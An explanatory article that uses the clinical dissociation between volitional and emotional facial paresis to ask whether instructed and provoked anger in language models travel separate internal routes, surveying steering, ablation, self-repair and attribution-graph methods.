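# Do instructions and emotions reach a language model's output by separate internal routes?

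## Voluntary and emotional facial movement, and the question for language models

Volitional and emotional facial paresis (also called palsy) are two forms of partial facial paralysis that can follow a stroke, a tumour or another brain injury. A person with volitional facial paresis cannot lift one corner of the mouth when asked to smile, but smiles evenly at a joke. A person with emotional facial paresis smiles evenly when asked, but one side of the face stays slack at a joke. In both disorders, the facial muscles and facial nerve still work. Because either kind of smile can fail while the other survives (a double dissociation), neurologists have suspected since the nineteenth century that the two depend on partly separate pathways through the brain.

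Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar question. A model may write an angry reply because it was told to, or because a user has just insulted it. Researchers can read and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs, so they can test whether the instruction and the insult affect the reply through the same internal processes.

### Two patients and two pathways

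*Volitional type of facial palsy associated with pontine ischaemia* (Töpper, Kosinski and Mull, 1995) describes a 57-year-old man who suddenly lost strength in his left arm and leg. When he was asked to bare his teeth, the left corner of his mouth drooped. When he laughed, both sides of his mouth moved alike. A scan showed a stroke in the right upper pons, part of the brainstem. The stroke had interrupted fibres that descend from the motor cortex, where voluntary movements start, but had spared the tegmentum, the tissue behind those fibres.

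Damage at many points along those fibres can produce the same symptoms. *Cortical control of facial expression* (Müri, 2015), a review of the anatomy, lists reported lesions in the motor cortex, along the pyramidal tract (the main bundle of fibres for voluntary movement) and in the brainstem.

The lesions that cause the opposite disorder, emotional facial paresis, are more scattered. Hopf, Hopf and Müller-Forell (1992), in *Localization of emotional and volitional facial paresis*, reported seven patients whose faces moved normally on command but weakly with emotion. Their lesions were in areas including the white matter of the frontal lobe, the striatocapsular territory deep in the hemisphere, and the front and back of the thalamus. Strokes of the anterior cerebral artery can have a similar effect when they damage the midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemisphere. Gothard (2014),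 in *The amygdalo-motor pathways and the control of facial expressions*, cites patients of this kind who could move their faces at will but showed no spontaneous expression. Emotional paresis also occurs in people with temporal lobe epilepsy and scarring of the inner temporal lobe, which contains the amygdala, a structure that helps to evaluate faces and threats.

Miele, Lavorgna and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional facial palsy*, reviewed the published cases and placed most of these sites along a single pathway. On their account, the fibres for spontaneous smiling start in the medial frontal cortex, pass through the front part of the internal capsule and the thalamus, and run down the back of the upper brainstem, while the voluntary fibres run down the front. This fits well with the man whose pontine stroke was at the front, and with a report of emotional paresis after a stroke in the tegmentum,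 at the back. The brainstem cases are few, but they are the clearest evidence for two pathways.

Doctors can tell the disorders apart without equipment. Miele and colleagues advise the examiner to look at the face at rest, then ask the patient to raise the eyebrows, shut the eyes hard, show the teeth, whistle and puff out the cheeks, and finally to tell funny stories and watch the patient's mouth. A doctor who skips the stories will mistake emotional paresis for a normal face, which may be one reason the literature contains so few cases.

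The two pathways meet at or just above the facial nucleus, the cluster of motor neurons in the brainstem whose fibres form the facial nerve. Some voluntary fibres connect to the nucleus directly. Signals from the amygdala and hypothalamus probably arrive through intermediate neurons in the tegmentum, although Töpper and colleagues say that the emotional pathway in humans is unclear. Müri infers from the brainstem cases that the two systems stay independent all the way to the nucleus. Miele and colleagues suggest that they converge "perhaps" below the middle third of the pons. They also describe a patient whose paresis was on the same side as the stroke, which they take as a hint that the fibres stay apart even after crossing the midline, but one patient is weak evidence for this.

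Töpper and colleagues reject an explanation of the spared laugh that requires no second pathway. Laughing moves both halves of the face together, so each hemisphere might drive both halves during laughter, and the healthy hemisphere could then cover for the injured one. If so, laughter should usually survive one-sided damage, but they say that the overwhelming majority of patients with hemispheric damage to the descending motor tracts have both volitional and emotional paresis. Müri adds that emotional paresis affects one side of the face, so each hemisphere seems to control emotional movement on the opposite side.

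### How clean the separation is

That reply to the objection has a drawback, because if most hemispheric lesions weaken both kinds of movement, the pure cases are exceptions. Gothard describes a clearer separation, in which patients with strokes of the middle cerebral artery, which supplies the motor and premotor cortex, cannot smile symmetrically on request but smile normally at jokes. Neither side reports how often the pure cases occur. Single case reports are a poor guide to frequency because doctors write up the striking patients.

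Emotional paresis on its own is far less frequent than the volitional kind, according to Müri, who also warns that findings conflict because lesions often cover more than one key structure. Krippl, Karim and Brechmann (2015), in *Neuronal correlates of voluntary facial movements*, cite two conflicting cases. Both patients had strokes in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temporal and frontal lobes, on both sides of the brain. One lost voluntary facial movement but kept emotional movement, and the other showed the reverse pattern. Either the strokes differed in some important detail, or the label "insula" is too coarse to identify which pathway failed.

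The cortex also lacks a neat division between voluntary and emotional control. Five cortical areas in each hemisphere send fibres to the facial nucleus. The anatomist Robert Morecraft and colleagues mapped much of this wiring in monkeys, and both Müri and Gothard rely on their work. Two of the areas, the primary motor cortex and the ventrolateral premotor cortex, lie on the outer side of the hemisphere. The other three, on the inner side, are the supplementary motor area and two face areas in the midcingulate cortex, which Morecraft labelled M3 (front) and M4 (rear). Müri assigns the primary motor, premotor and supplementary motor areas to voluntary control and the cingulate areas to emotional expression.

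These areas also differ in which part of the face they control. The primary motor cortex, the premotor cortex and M4 mainly control the lower face, while the supplementary motor area and M3 mainly control the upper face. M4 can therefore move the mouth, and it receives strong limbic input (from the structures most involved in emotion). It also lies outside the territory of the middle cerebral artery. Müri suggests that M4 may allow a patient with a motor cortex stroke to smile at a joke. In support of this, Gothard reports the opposite case, in which surgical removal of the inner wall of the hemisphere, including M4, impairs smiling but leaves voluntary smiles intact.

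Some areas appear to serve both kinds of movement. Müri puts the supplementary motor area on the voluntary side, yet Miele and colleagues list damage there among the reported causes of emotional paresis. The amygdala also connects to both sides. In Gothard's diagram it projects directly to M3 and M4, as one would expect, but also to the supplementary motor area and the ventrolateral premotor cortex. The function of these projections is less certain. In recordings from monkeys, amygdala neurons responded mainly after the facial muscles had begun to move, and Gothard takes this to mean that the amygdala may be monitoring the expression more than starting it.

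Patients with Parkinson's disease show the same dissociation less clearly. They often keep voluntary facial movement while their spontaneous expression fades, which fits the two-pathway account. *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease through the whistle–smile reflex* (Martini, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) tested spontaneous expression by asking people to whistle and watching for the involuntary smile that often follows, because whistling for a doctor feels slightly silly. Raters saw a smile in 22 of 50 patients and in 16 of 22 healthy people of similar age. But posed smiles can also be impaired, and the disease affects too many circuits to locate either pathway.

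The strongest recent challenge comes from recordings in macaques. Vázquez, Ianni and colleagues (2025), in *Neural synchrony links sensorimotor cortices in a network for facial motor control*, placed electrodes in M3, which is in the cingulate cortex, and in three outer areas: the primary motor cortex, the premotor cortex and an area that registers touch on the face. When they stimulated any one of the four, the others responded. They also recorded while two monkeys made threatening faces, smacked their lips (a friendly signal) or chewed. Rhythms in M3 and the outer areas were synchronised during all three, at higher frequencies during the social expressions than during chewing. From related recordings, Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy of dynamic and stable codes*, concluded that every area took part about equally in every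 gesture, but with different timing. Activity in the outer areas changed quickly as the face moved, while the pattern in M3 held steady from before the movement until it was under way.

Ianni and colleagues say that this overturns the classic view of the cortex. Sebastian Korb, a psychologist at the University of Essex, was less sure in The Transmitter's *Some facial expressions are less reflexive than previously thought*. He said that people with damage to the outer motor areas can typically still smile with both sides of the face, and that something must explain this. Michael Platt of the University of Pennsylvania suggested how both findings could be true: "There's a difference between what an area does and what information is available there." Recording from an area shows what information is present there, which may differ from what fails when the area is damaged.

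Doctors at the bedside compare one movement, the smile, when it is made on request and when it is prompted by emotion. The monkey recordings compare different movements as well as different causes, because the voluntary movement was chewing and no monkey made a threatening face on request. The recordings still make two fully separate routes through the cortex unlikely. They don't contradict the brainstem cases, and the published abstract by Vázquez and colleagues limits its conclusion to "the cortical level". *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, September 2026), a survey, still describes separate sources for the two kinds of input to the facial nucleus. Voluntary movement is driven by primary motor and premotor cortex, and emotional expression by mostly subcortical structures along with the cingulate motor cortex. A reasonable summary is that the cortical areas are heavily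 interconnected, but a lesion can sometimes damage one of the two sets of descending fibres without the other, and both sets lead to the facial nucleus.

Psychologists use this arrangement to explain why people's faces show emotion against their will. If the emotional pathway has its own access to the facial nucleus, keeping a straight face through the voluntary pathway does not shut off the emotional one, and some movement may get through. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding*, connect the two systems with micro-expressions, involuntary movements lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second that people show when they try to hide what they feel. Müri concludes, conversely, that nobody can produce a genuine emotional expression at will, because the voluntary system has no access to the emotional pattern. Some clinical evidence supports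 the idea that the voluntary system inhibits the emotional one. In volitional paresis, emotional movement on the weak side is sometimes exaggerated, which Miele and colleagues attribute to the loss of constant inhibition from the voluntary centres. Leakage alone would not prove that there are two pathways, because a single pathway with imperfect inhibition would also leak.

### What a language model does with an order and an insult

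A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Producing an angry paragraph takes a hundred or more repetitions of these steps.

Almost all current models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If *x*ₗ is the vector at one token before layer *l*, then, leaving out some rescaling,

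*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *a*ₗ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m*ₗ that of its MLP, or multilayer perceptron.

Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head gives the current token and every earlier one a weight, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. An instruction in the first line of a conversation can therefore affect a word several pages later. The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

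The model's activations are the numbers it computes at each of these places as it processes a text. The activations at a given layer and token form a vector, and we can picture this vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. We can then test whether the point moves in a consistent direction when the text is about an emotion such as anger.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which includes furious and calm letters, orders, and descriptions of people following them. In post-training, developers adjust the model with examples of good answers and rewards for answers that people or other programs rate highly. Post-training gives the model a default character, usually helpful and even-tempered, which researchers call the assistant persona. A business that builds a product on the model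 can then add a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation describing how the assistant should behave.

Suppose a shop's chatbot writes the same curt, hostile reply, word for word, in two conversations. In the first, its system prompt includes an instruction to answer every question about refunds furiously, and a customer politely asks how long a refund takes. In the second, there is no such instruction, but the customer has spent six messages calling the chatbot a liar and an idiot. (Post-training makes the second reply uncommon in commercial assistants, though not impossible.) Nobody could tell from the text of the replies which one had been ordered.

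The first reply is instruction-driven output, meaning that it has a feature, in this case anger, because the prompt orders it. The second is affect-driven output if the prompt does not order any emotion and the reply is angry because representations of emotion are active inside the model. The term "affect-driven" does not imply that the model feels anything. A hostile reply to an insult is not necessarily affect-driven, since the model might be reproducing a common pattern in written quarrels. A route is a set of internal components or directions through which a cause changes the output. The question is whether the order and the insult produce angry replies through the same route or through partly separate ones.

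Two altered copies of the model would correspond to the two patients. One would no longer write angrily when instructed but would still answer the insult with anger, and the other would do the reverse. Researchers can try to produce such copies by steering, which adds a vector to the activations, or by ablation, which removes a component. They can also use an attribution graph to trace what contributed to a reply.

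It isn't obvious whether to expect one route or two. Adolphs distinguishes the state of an emotion from the concept of it, using the example of S.M., a patient who had lost the amygdala on both sides. S.M. handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear, yet could explain perfectly well what causes fear and how frightened people behave. Adolphs remarks that this conceptual knowledge is just what a large language model would have. If a model has only the concept, one might expect a single route, with the order and the insult both drawing on what the model has learned about how angry people write. Post-training gives some reason to expect separate routes, because it rewards following instructions of every sort. A model could acquire general machinery for following instructions about style that depends little on its representations of emotion.

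The two routes could also overlap, with the instructed one passing through part of the emotional one. An order to sound furious might activate the same representation of anger that the insult does, much as a person asked to smile might do so by remembering a joke. Removing that representation would abolish both angry replies, but removing whatever links the order to it would abolish only the ordered one. An experimenter who tried only the second removal would see half of the clinical pattern and could easily mistake it for the full pattern.

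## What counts as a route, and how three tools look for one

In the brain, the voluntary and emotional routes to a smile are bundles of fibres that a stroke can damage. In a language model, every layer instead adds to the same residual stream, so whether instructions and emotions take separate routes depends partly on what we count as a route.

### Three definitions

The most anatomical definition of a route is the set of attention heads and neurons through which a cause changes the output. Two causes share a route if they depend on the same heads and neurons. The set can be small. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that could shift the persona of a reply on their own. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) similarly identifies neurons and heads for particular emotions.

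A second definition treats a route as a subspace of the residual stream, regardless of which heads and neurons write to it. This can give a different answer from the first definition. One head can write anger along one direction and formality along another, so an order and an insult could share a head but use different subspaces. Two heads in different layers can also write along the same direction.

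Under the third definition, a route is a chain of causal steps from particular tokens in the prompt to a particular token in the reply. The instruction is in the shop's system prompt and the insult is in the customer's message, so the two routes always start at different tokens, but we still have to find out where they meet.

Each of the three tools suits one or two of these definitions. Ablating heads and neurons tests for parts, steering and directional ablation test for subspaces, and attribution graphs trace paths. A finding under one definition may not hold under the others, so papers that disagree about whether a model has "separate mechanisms" may only be using different definitions.

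### Three hypotheses

Take the shop's chatbot again, with its two identical hostile replies, one ordered and one provoked by insults. There are three main possibilities for what happens between the prompt and the reply:

- **One shared route.** Once the model has processed the words of the order or the insult, the same components produce the anger in both cases.
- **Two separate routes.** The order and the insult act through different components until the output.
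- **Separate early stages and a shared late stage.** Different components handle the order and the insult, but both sets feed a common stage that makes the reply angry.

These hypotheses differ in what should happen when an experimenter removes something.

| What the experimenter removes | One shared route | Two separate routes | Separate early stages, shared late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early component active for the order | Both replies lose anger | Only the ordered reply loses anger | Only the ordered reply loses anger |
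| An early component active for the insult | Both replies lose anger | Only the provoked reply loses anger | Only the provoked reply loses anger |
| A late component active for the order | Both replies lose anger | Only the ordered reply loses anger | Both replies lose anger |

The first two rows have the same entries for the second and third hypotheses. A double dissociation produced by early damage would therefore rule out a single shared route, but only the late removal can show whether the routes join later.

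"Until the output" also needs a boundary, because the same final matrix turns the vector into word scores for every reply. A sensible boundary is just before the components that promote specific words. These are the model's nearest equivalent to the facial nucleus, which both smiles use even though their pathways count as separate.

As mentioned earlier, an order might work by activating the same representation of anger that an insult does. This would be a version of the third hypothesis in which the insult, unlike the order, has little or no early stage of its own.

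Removing something the model needs to write English at all would weaken both replies under all three hypotheses. Experimenters therefore have to check that the model can still write calm replies, and replies in other styles it is told to use, after the removal.

### Steering

To steer a model towards anger, researchers first need a direction for it. The usual recipe is the difference in means. They collect a set *A* of angry texts and a set *C* of calm ones, record the activation vector *h* at one layer for each text, and subtract one average from the other:

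*v* = (mean of *h* over *A*) − (mean of *h* over *C*)

While the model writes a reply to some new prompt, they add a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from anger.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two angry texts give (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 6). Two calm texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 4). A neutral question about refunds gives *h* = (2, 1). With α = 1, the steered activation is (5, 5), close to the angry average, so later layers receive roughly what an angry text would give them. With α = 0.5, it is (3.5, 3), about halfway from the neutral activation to the angry average.

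If the model then writes an angry reply to the neutral question, the added vector was sufficient to produce anger. That does not show that the model uses this direction when it becomes angry without steering. Steering also does little to distinguish the three hypotheses, because under all of them, steering at any point along any working route should produce anger.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering a model with instructing it. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction and ran the same words through the model again without the instruction. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other to find what the instruction had changed at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic made large changes at some tokens and hardly any at others, and they saw similar patterns for other traits and models. Ordinary steering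 adds the same vector at every token. The two methods can therefore produce similar text through different internal changes, so a vector that makes a model angry doesn't necessarily change its activations the way an instruction to be angry does.

The texts used to compute a vector matter as much as the formula. Researchers often produce the two sets of texts by instructing a model to display a trait and then to avoid it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) did this for 53 traits. The resulting vector may track the instruction as well as the trait. This is a serious flaw in a study of separate routes, because an anger vector that also encodes the instruction to act angry will make the two routes look more alike than they are. A cleaner design would extract one vector from anger the model was told to show and another from anger that was provoked.

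A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Some traits are already so strong by default that steering can add little. For others, the usual method of finding a vector fails. Zeng and colleagues could not get a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples they needed, but a vector taken from a fine-tuned copy did work on the original. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering makes text incoherent well before scores on standard knowledge tests fall. We can learn little from incoherent text about the route by which a model produces an angry reply.

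### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation is the opposite test, in which the experimenter removes a component's normal output and checks whether the reply is still angry. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other text. If the provoked reply loses its anger but is otherwise intact, the component was necessary for that anger, at least on those prompts.

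Directional ablation leaves every component in place and removes one direction from the activations. If *v* has length 1, the formula is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The dot product *h*·*v* multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the amount of *h* that lies along *v*. The steering vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit vector *v* = (0.6, 0.8). For the angry text (4, 7), the dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), whose dot product with *v* is zero, so later layers can no longer use anything along that direction.

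Removal is less neutral than it sounds. In the same example, the calm texts also have something along *v*, 2.8 on average, and the angry texts have 7.8. Setting the amount to zero takes the model well past calm, to a value that neither kind of text produces. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a scale for this. For a matched pair of prompts, let *m* be the midpoint of the two values, let Δ be the partner's value minus the original's, and let *a* be the value that the experimenter sets. The dose is then

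λ = 2(*m* − *a*)/Δ

A dose of 1 keeps the original prompt's value, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the partner's value. If we treat the two averages as a pair, *m* is 5.3 and Δ is −5, so setting the amount to zero is a dose of about −2.1. If an angry reply vanishes under such an ablation, the cause may be the extreme calm signal the experimenter added, rather than the lack of an angry one. Setting the amount to the midpoint, 5.3, would test more fairly whether the difference matters.

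An ablation can also miss a component that matters because later layers make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a player is known for. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and tracked the score of the intact model's top-ranked word.

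If nothing compensated, removing a layer should lower that score by at least the layer's own contribution, and by more if later layers had relied on it. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. (In one example, layer 20 made up for layer 18.) Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training to make it robust, but the Chinchilla model was not trained this way, so that practice cannot explain the result.

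Ahmad and colleagues argue that later layers do nothing new when they appear to detect and repair damage. They studied four open-weight models judging statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then turned that signal down in steps. Most later components changed in proportion to the signal, whereas backups should have stayed inactive until it was nearly gone and then switched on. Of 81 later directions that the core neurons could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the core neurons. On this account, the later components had been opposing the core neurons all along, and weakening those neurons released them. The evidence comes mainly from one task, measured at a single answer token, so it may not apply to longer emotional text such as an angry paragraph.

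Under both accounts, an ablation that eliminates provoked anger but spares ordered anger has two possible explanations. The component may have had no role in the ordered reply, or it may have had the same role in both replies, with later layers making up for its loss only in the ordered one. The second explanation would mean that a dissociation can occur without separate routes. Experimenters can partly guard against this by measuring how much the later layers change after each removal, and by also removing the components likely to compensate.

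### Attribution graphs

Steering and ablation require a guess about where to intervene. Attribution graphs are built backwards from the output, so they can suggest steps that nobody thought to test. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the best-known version in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

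A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be unreadable. The researchers therefore train a replacement model, in which a much larger set of units called features imitates the MLP layers. Only a few features are active at any token, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or an upcoming rhyming word. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The imitation is rough. For a smaller 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

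To study one prompt, the researchers patch the replacement to match the original exactly. They add error terms to make up the differences and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the patched copy behaves identically to the original only on that prompt.

With those parts fixed, the direct effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is *aₛw*, where *aₛ* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection from *s* to *t*. This product is the strength of the edge between them. If a Dallas feature had an activation of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 2 to the Texas feature. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen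 and colleagues prune whatever has little influence on the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

The clearest published example begins with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced that word back through these steps:

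1. The token "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The token "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital both activate features that promote the word "Austin".
4. Those features raise the score of "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas, which bypasses Texas, also contributes.

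The graph describes the replacement model, so they checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital features, the features for naming a capital weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

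These interventions show that a model can have early branches that join late and that experimenters can damage separately. But the model needs both Dallas and "capital" to reach its answer, whereas an order or an insult can each cause the same anger on its own. In the same paper, a graph for opposites separates content from manner of expression. The researchers could change the operation (from opposites to synonyms), the word it applied to, or the language of the answer without changing the other two. So a model could plausibly also handle "angrily" separately from what it is angry about, although for some of these swaps the researchers had to set features to several times their natural strength.

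Because the method keeps attention weights fixed, its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. This limitation matters for both orders and emotions. An order at the top of a long conversation can reach the reply only through attention. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the graph for a multiple-choice question traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but doesn't show how the model identified the correct option. Similarly, if a model is told to reply furiously, a graph could trace its outburst to the word "furiously" without explaining what made the model obey. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

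Graphs also leave out suppressed features, which are the ones that matter when a reply withholds anger. Each graph explains only one token, so a single graph can't show how hostility builds up over many tokens. Lindsey and colleagues reported that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

No published graph appears to trace both an order to be angry and an emotional situation to the same reply. Several come close, and the closest for orders is in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which builds graphs over whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. Its test used a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight user queries, each meant to call on one paragraph. The graphs showed what share of the reply's attribution came from each paragraph, so the method could in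 principle compare an order with an insult in the same conversation.

For emotions, *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attention heads around the middle of a model that handle particular groups of emotions, and late heads that handle all of them. This resembles the third hypothesis, except that the branches are different emotions rather than different causes of one emotion. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) identifies heads and MLPs that push a speech model towards each of three emotions. Most of the influential components were late MLPs, and some appeared for all three emotions.

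The missing experiment would be fairly easy to start. A researcher could find a hostile word that a model produces both when told to and when insulted, make a graph for each prompt, and compare their features. Shared features throughout the middle layers would suggest one route, while features that differ until the word itself would suggest two. Anthropic released a free library for making these graphs on open-weight models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and the website Neuronpedia hosts the graphs and replications by researchers from several organisations. Grouping features by hand is slow, but this step is becoming automated. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the task to a language model, which recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one.

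### Directions that work but may not be the model's own

Vectors that point in quite different directions can have the same effect. So if a researcher extracts one vector from anger the model was ordered to express and another from anger that was provoked, a difference in direction does not by itself show that there are two routes.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small pushes, the change in the output scores is approximately α*Jv*, where *J* is a matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some vector *v*₀, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, so adding *v*₀ to the steering vector does not change the output. In the two-number example, if later layers read only the first number, the vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) have exactly the same effect. They are more than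 90 degrees apart, but nobody could tell from the replies which one the model uses.

The proof treats one prompt at a time. Since *J* changes with the prompt, a *v*₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have some effect on another, so trying many prompts should narrow the choice of vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also ran experiments on two models and five traits, such as politeness and formality. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and scored the replies with automatic classifiers. The scores differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally treat as negligible. However, the added vectors had length 1, which weakens the test. If the steering vector was much longer than that, adding them would barely have changed its direction.

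Their other comparison is more informative. For each trait, they took a second vector, the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors were often nearly at right angles, yet the replies' scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations for every trait. In the most extreme case, sentiment in the Llama model, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (their cosine was −0.54, where 1 means identical directions and −1 means opposite ones), and the scores still differed by only 0.19. They conclude that many different vectors are equivalent, which may be right, but neither vector may have changed the sentiment much. A low cosine between an "ordered anger" vector and a "provoked anger" vector would therefore not establish two routes, because the vectors might differ only in parts that later layers ignore.

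A direction can also change the output through a path that is normally dormant, an error often called the subspace illusion. Suppose the first number in the activation is 2 for angry prompts and 0 for calm ones, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0, but raising it would make the reply angry. In normal use, anger reaches the output through some other component. An experimenter tests the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), by setting a calm prompt's value along it to that of an angry prompt. This changes the calm prompt's activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The reply turns angry because the second number is now 1, which never happens in normal use.

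Directional ablation has the same flaw. Removing the diagonal from the angry prompt changes (2, 0) to (1, −1), and if a negative second number makes later layers produce calmer text, the output becomes less angry. The direction would then pass the tests for both sufficiency and necessity without being part of the model's own route.

Ahmad and colleagues mention that researchers dispute how much dormant paths explain the results of such experiments. An experimenter can at least test the two parts of a direction separately and check whether the part that affects the reply also varies between ordinary angry and calm prompts, which it does not in this example.

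## Instructions, and personas set by prompt or by training

To find the route by which an instruction makes a reply angry, researchers need replies that are angry only because of an instruction. Ordinary prompts often mix instructions with other causes. For instance, a shop might tell its chatbot to play a grumpy old sailor without saying how the sailor should treat customers.

### Which replies count as ordered

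Researchers who study instruction-following mostly pick clear cases of instructions. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) define an instruction as a self-contained constraint on one aspect of the output, which a user can attach to many different requests. Both "answer using at most three sentences" and "answer furiously" fit this definition, since either could follow a question about refunds or the moons of Jupiter.

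An implied request is less clear. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord kept my deposit and laughed at me. Write him the letter he deserves." The prompt doesn't mention anger, but a mild letter would probably disappoint the user. A rough test for whether a prompt contains an instruction to be angry is to add "keep it calm" and see whether the two conflict. The addition contradicts "Answer furiously" but not an insult, so only the first counts as an instruction. The landlord prompt falls in between, because a calm threat of legal action may be the letter he deserves. Experimenters looking for separate routes would do better to leave such prompts out.

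A system prompt that assigns a character creates a different difficulty. If the prompt is "You are Marta, a chef with a vicious temper" and a user then plays a slow waiter, a furious reply has two causes in sequence. The prompt gives Marta her temper, and then the waiter provokes her. The reply is driven by instruction to the extent that the temper came from the prompt. If the prompt had been only "You are Marta, a chef", the anger would have come from the situation and from whatever the model has learned about chefs. Much of the research on personas uses prompts that state the trait outright, as the first one does.

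Text can also shape a reply by setting a pattern, without instructing or provoking the model. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests instructions against such patterns. In its test conversations, a user tells the model to behave in one way, such as adopting a persona, while a series of earlier assistant turns, written by the researchers, shows a competing pattern. A model that continued a run of angry replies might only be copying the pattern. Similarly, once the shop's chatbot has snapped at a customer twice, those replies could help cause a third outburst, so the first angry reply in a conversation is the safest one to study.

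### Vectors made from instructions

Stolfo and colleagues made a vector for each instruction by comparing prompts with and without it. For example, one prompt might be "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and its partner would add that the answer must be in JSON, a data format. Over many such pairs, they took the model's mean activation at the last token of the prompts with the instruction and subtracted the mean for the prompts without it. This mostly cancels out the topic of each request and leaves what the JSON instruction has in common across requests.

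For format instructions they also had a rule for how much of the vector to add. Let *u* be the vector rescaled to length 1, and let *z* be the average value of *h*·*u* over prompts that contain the instruction. For a new prompt with activation *h*, they add *cu*, where

*c* = *z* − *h*·*u*

If prompts demanding JSON average 9 along *u* and the new prompt is at 2, the method adds 7*u*. If the new prompt is already at 9, the method adds nothing. It makes this adjustment at one layer and at every token.

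The researchers multiplied the vectors by the matrix that turns activations into word scores to see what the vectors contained. The JSON vector raised the score of an opening curly bracket, and the German vector raised the scores of German words such as "die" and "im". The vector for answering in Urdu raised the scores of "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it seems to carry associations with Urdu as well as the instruction to write in it.

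When Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from orders not to use a certain word, the vector raised that word's score. To suppress the word, they had to subtract a vector built from orders to include it. Apparently the first vector represented the word much more strongly than the instruction to avoid it. A vector built from orders not to sound angry might likewise push a model towards anger.

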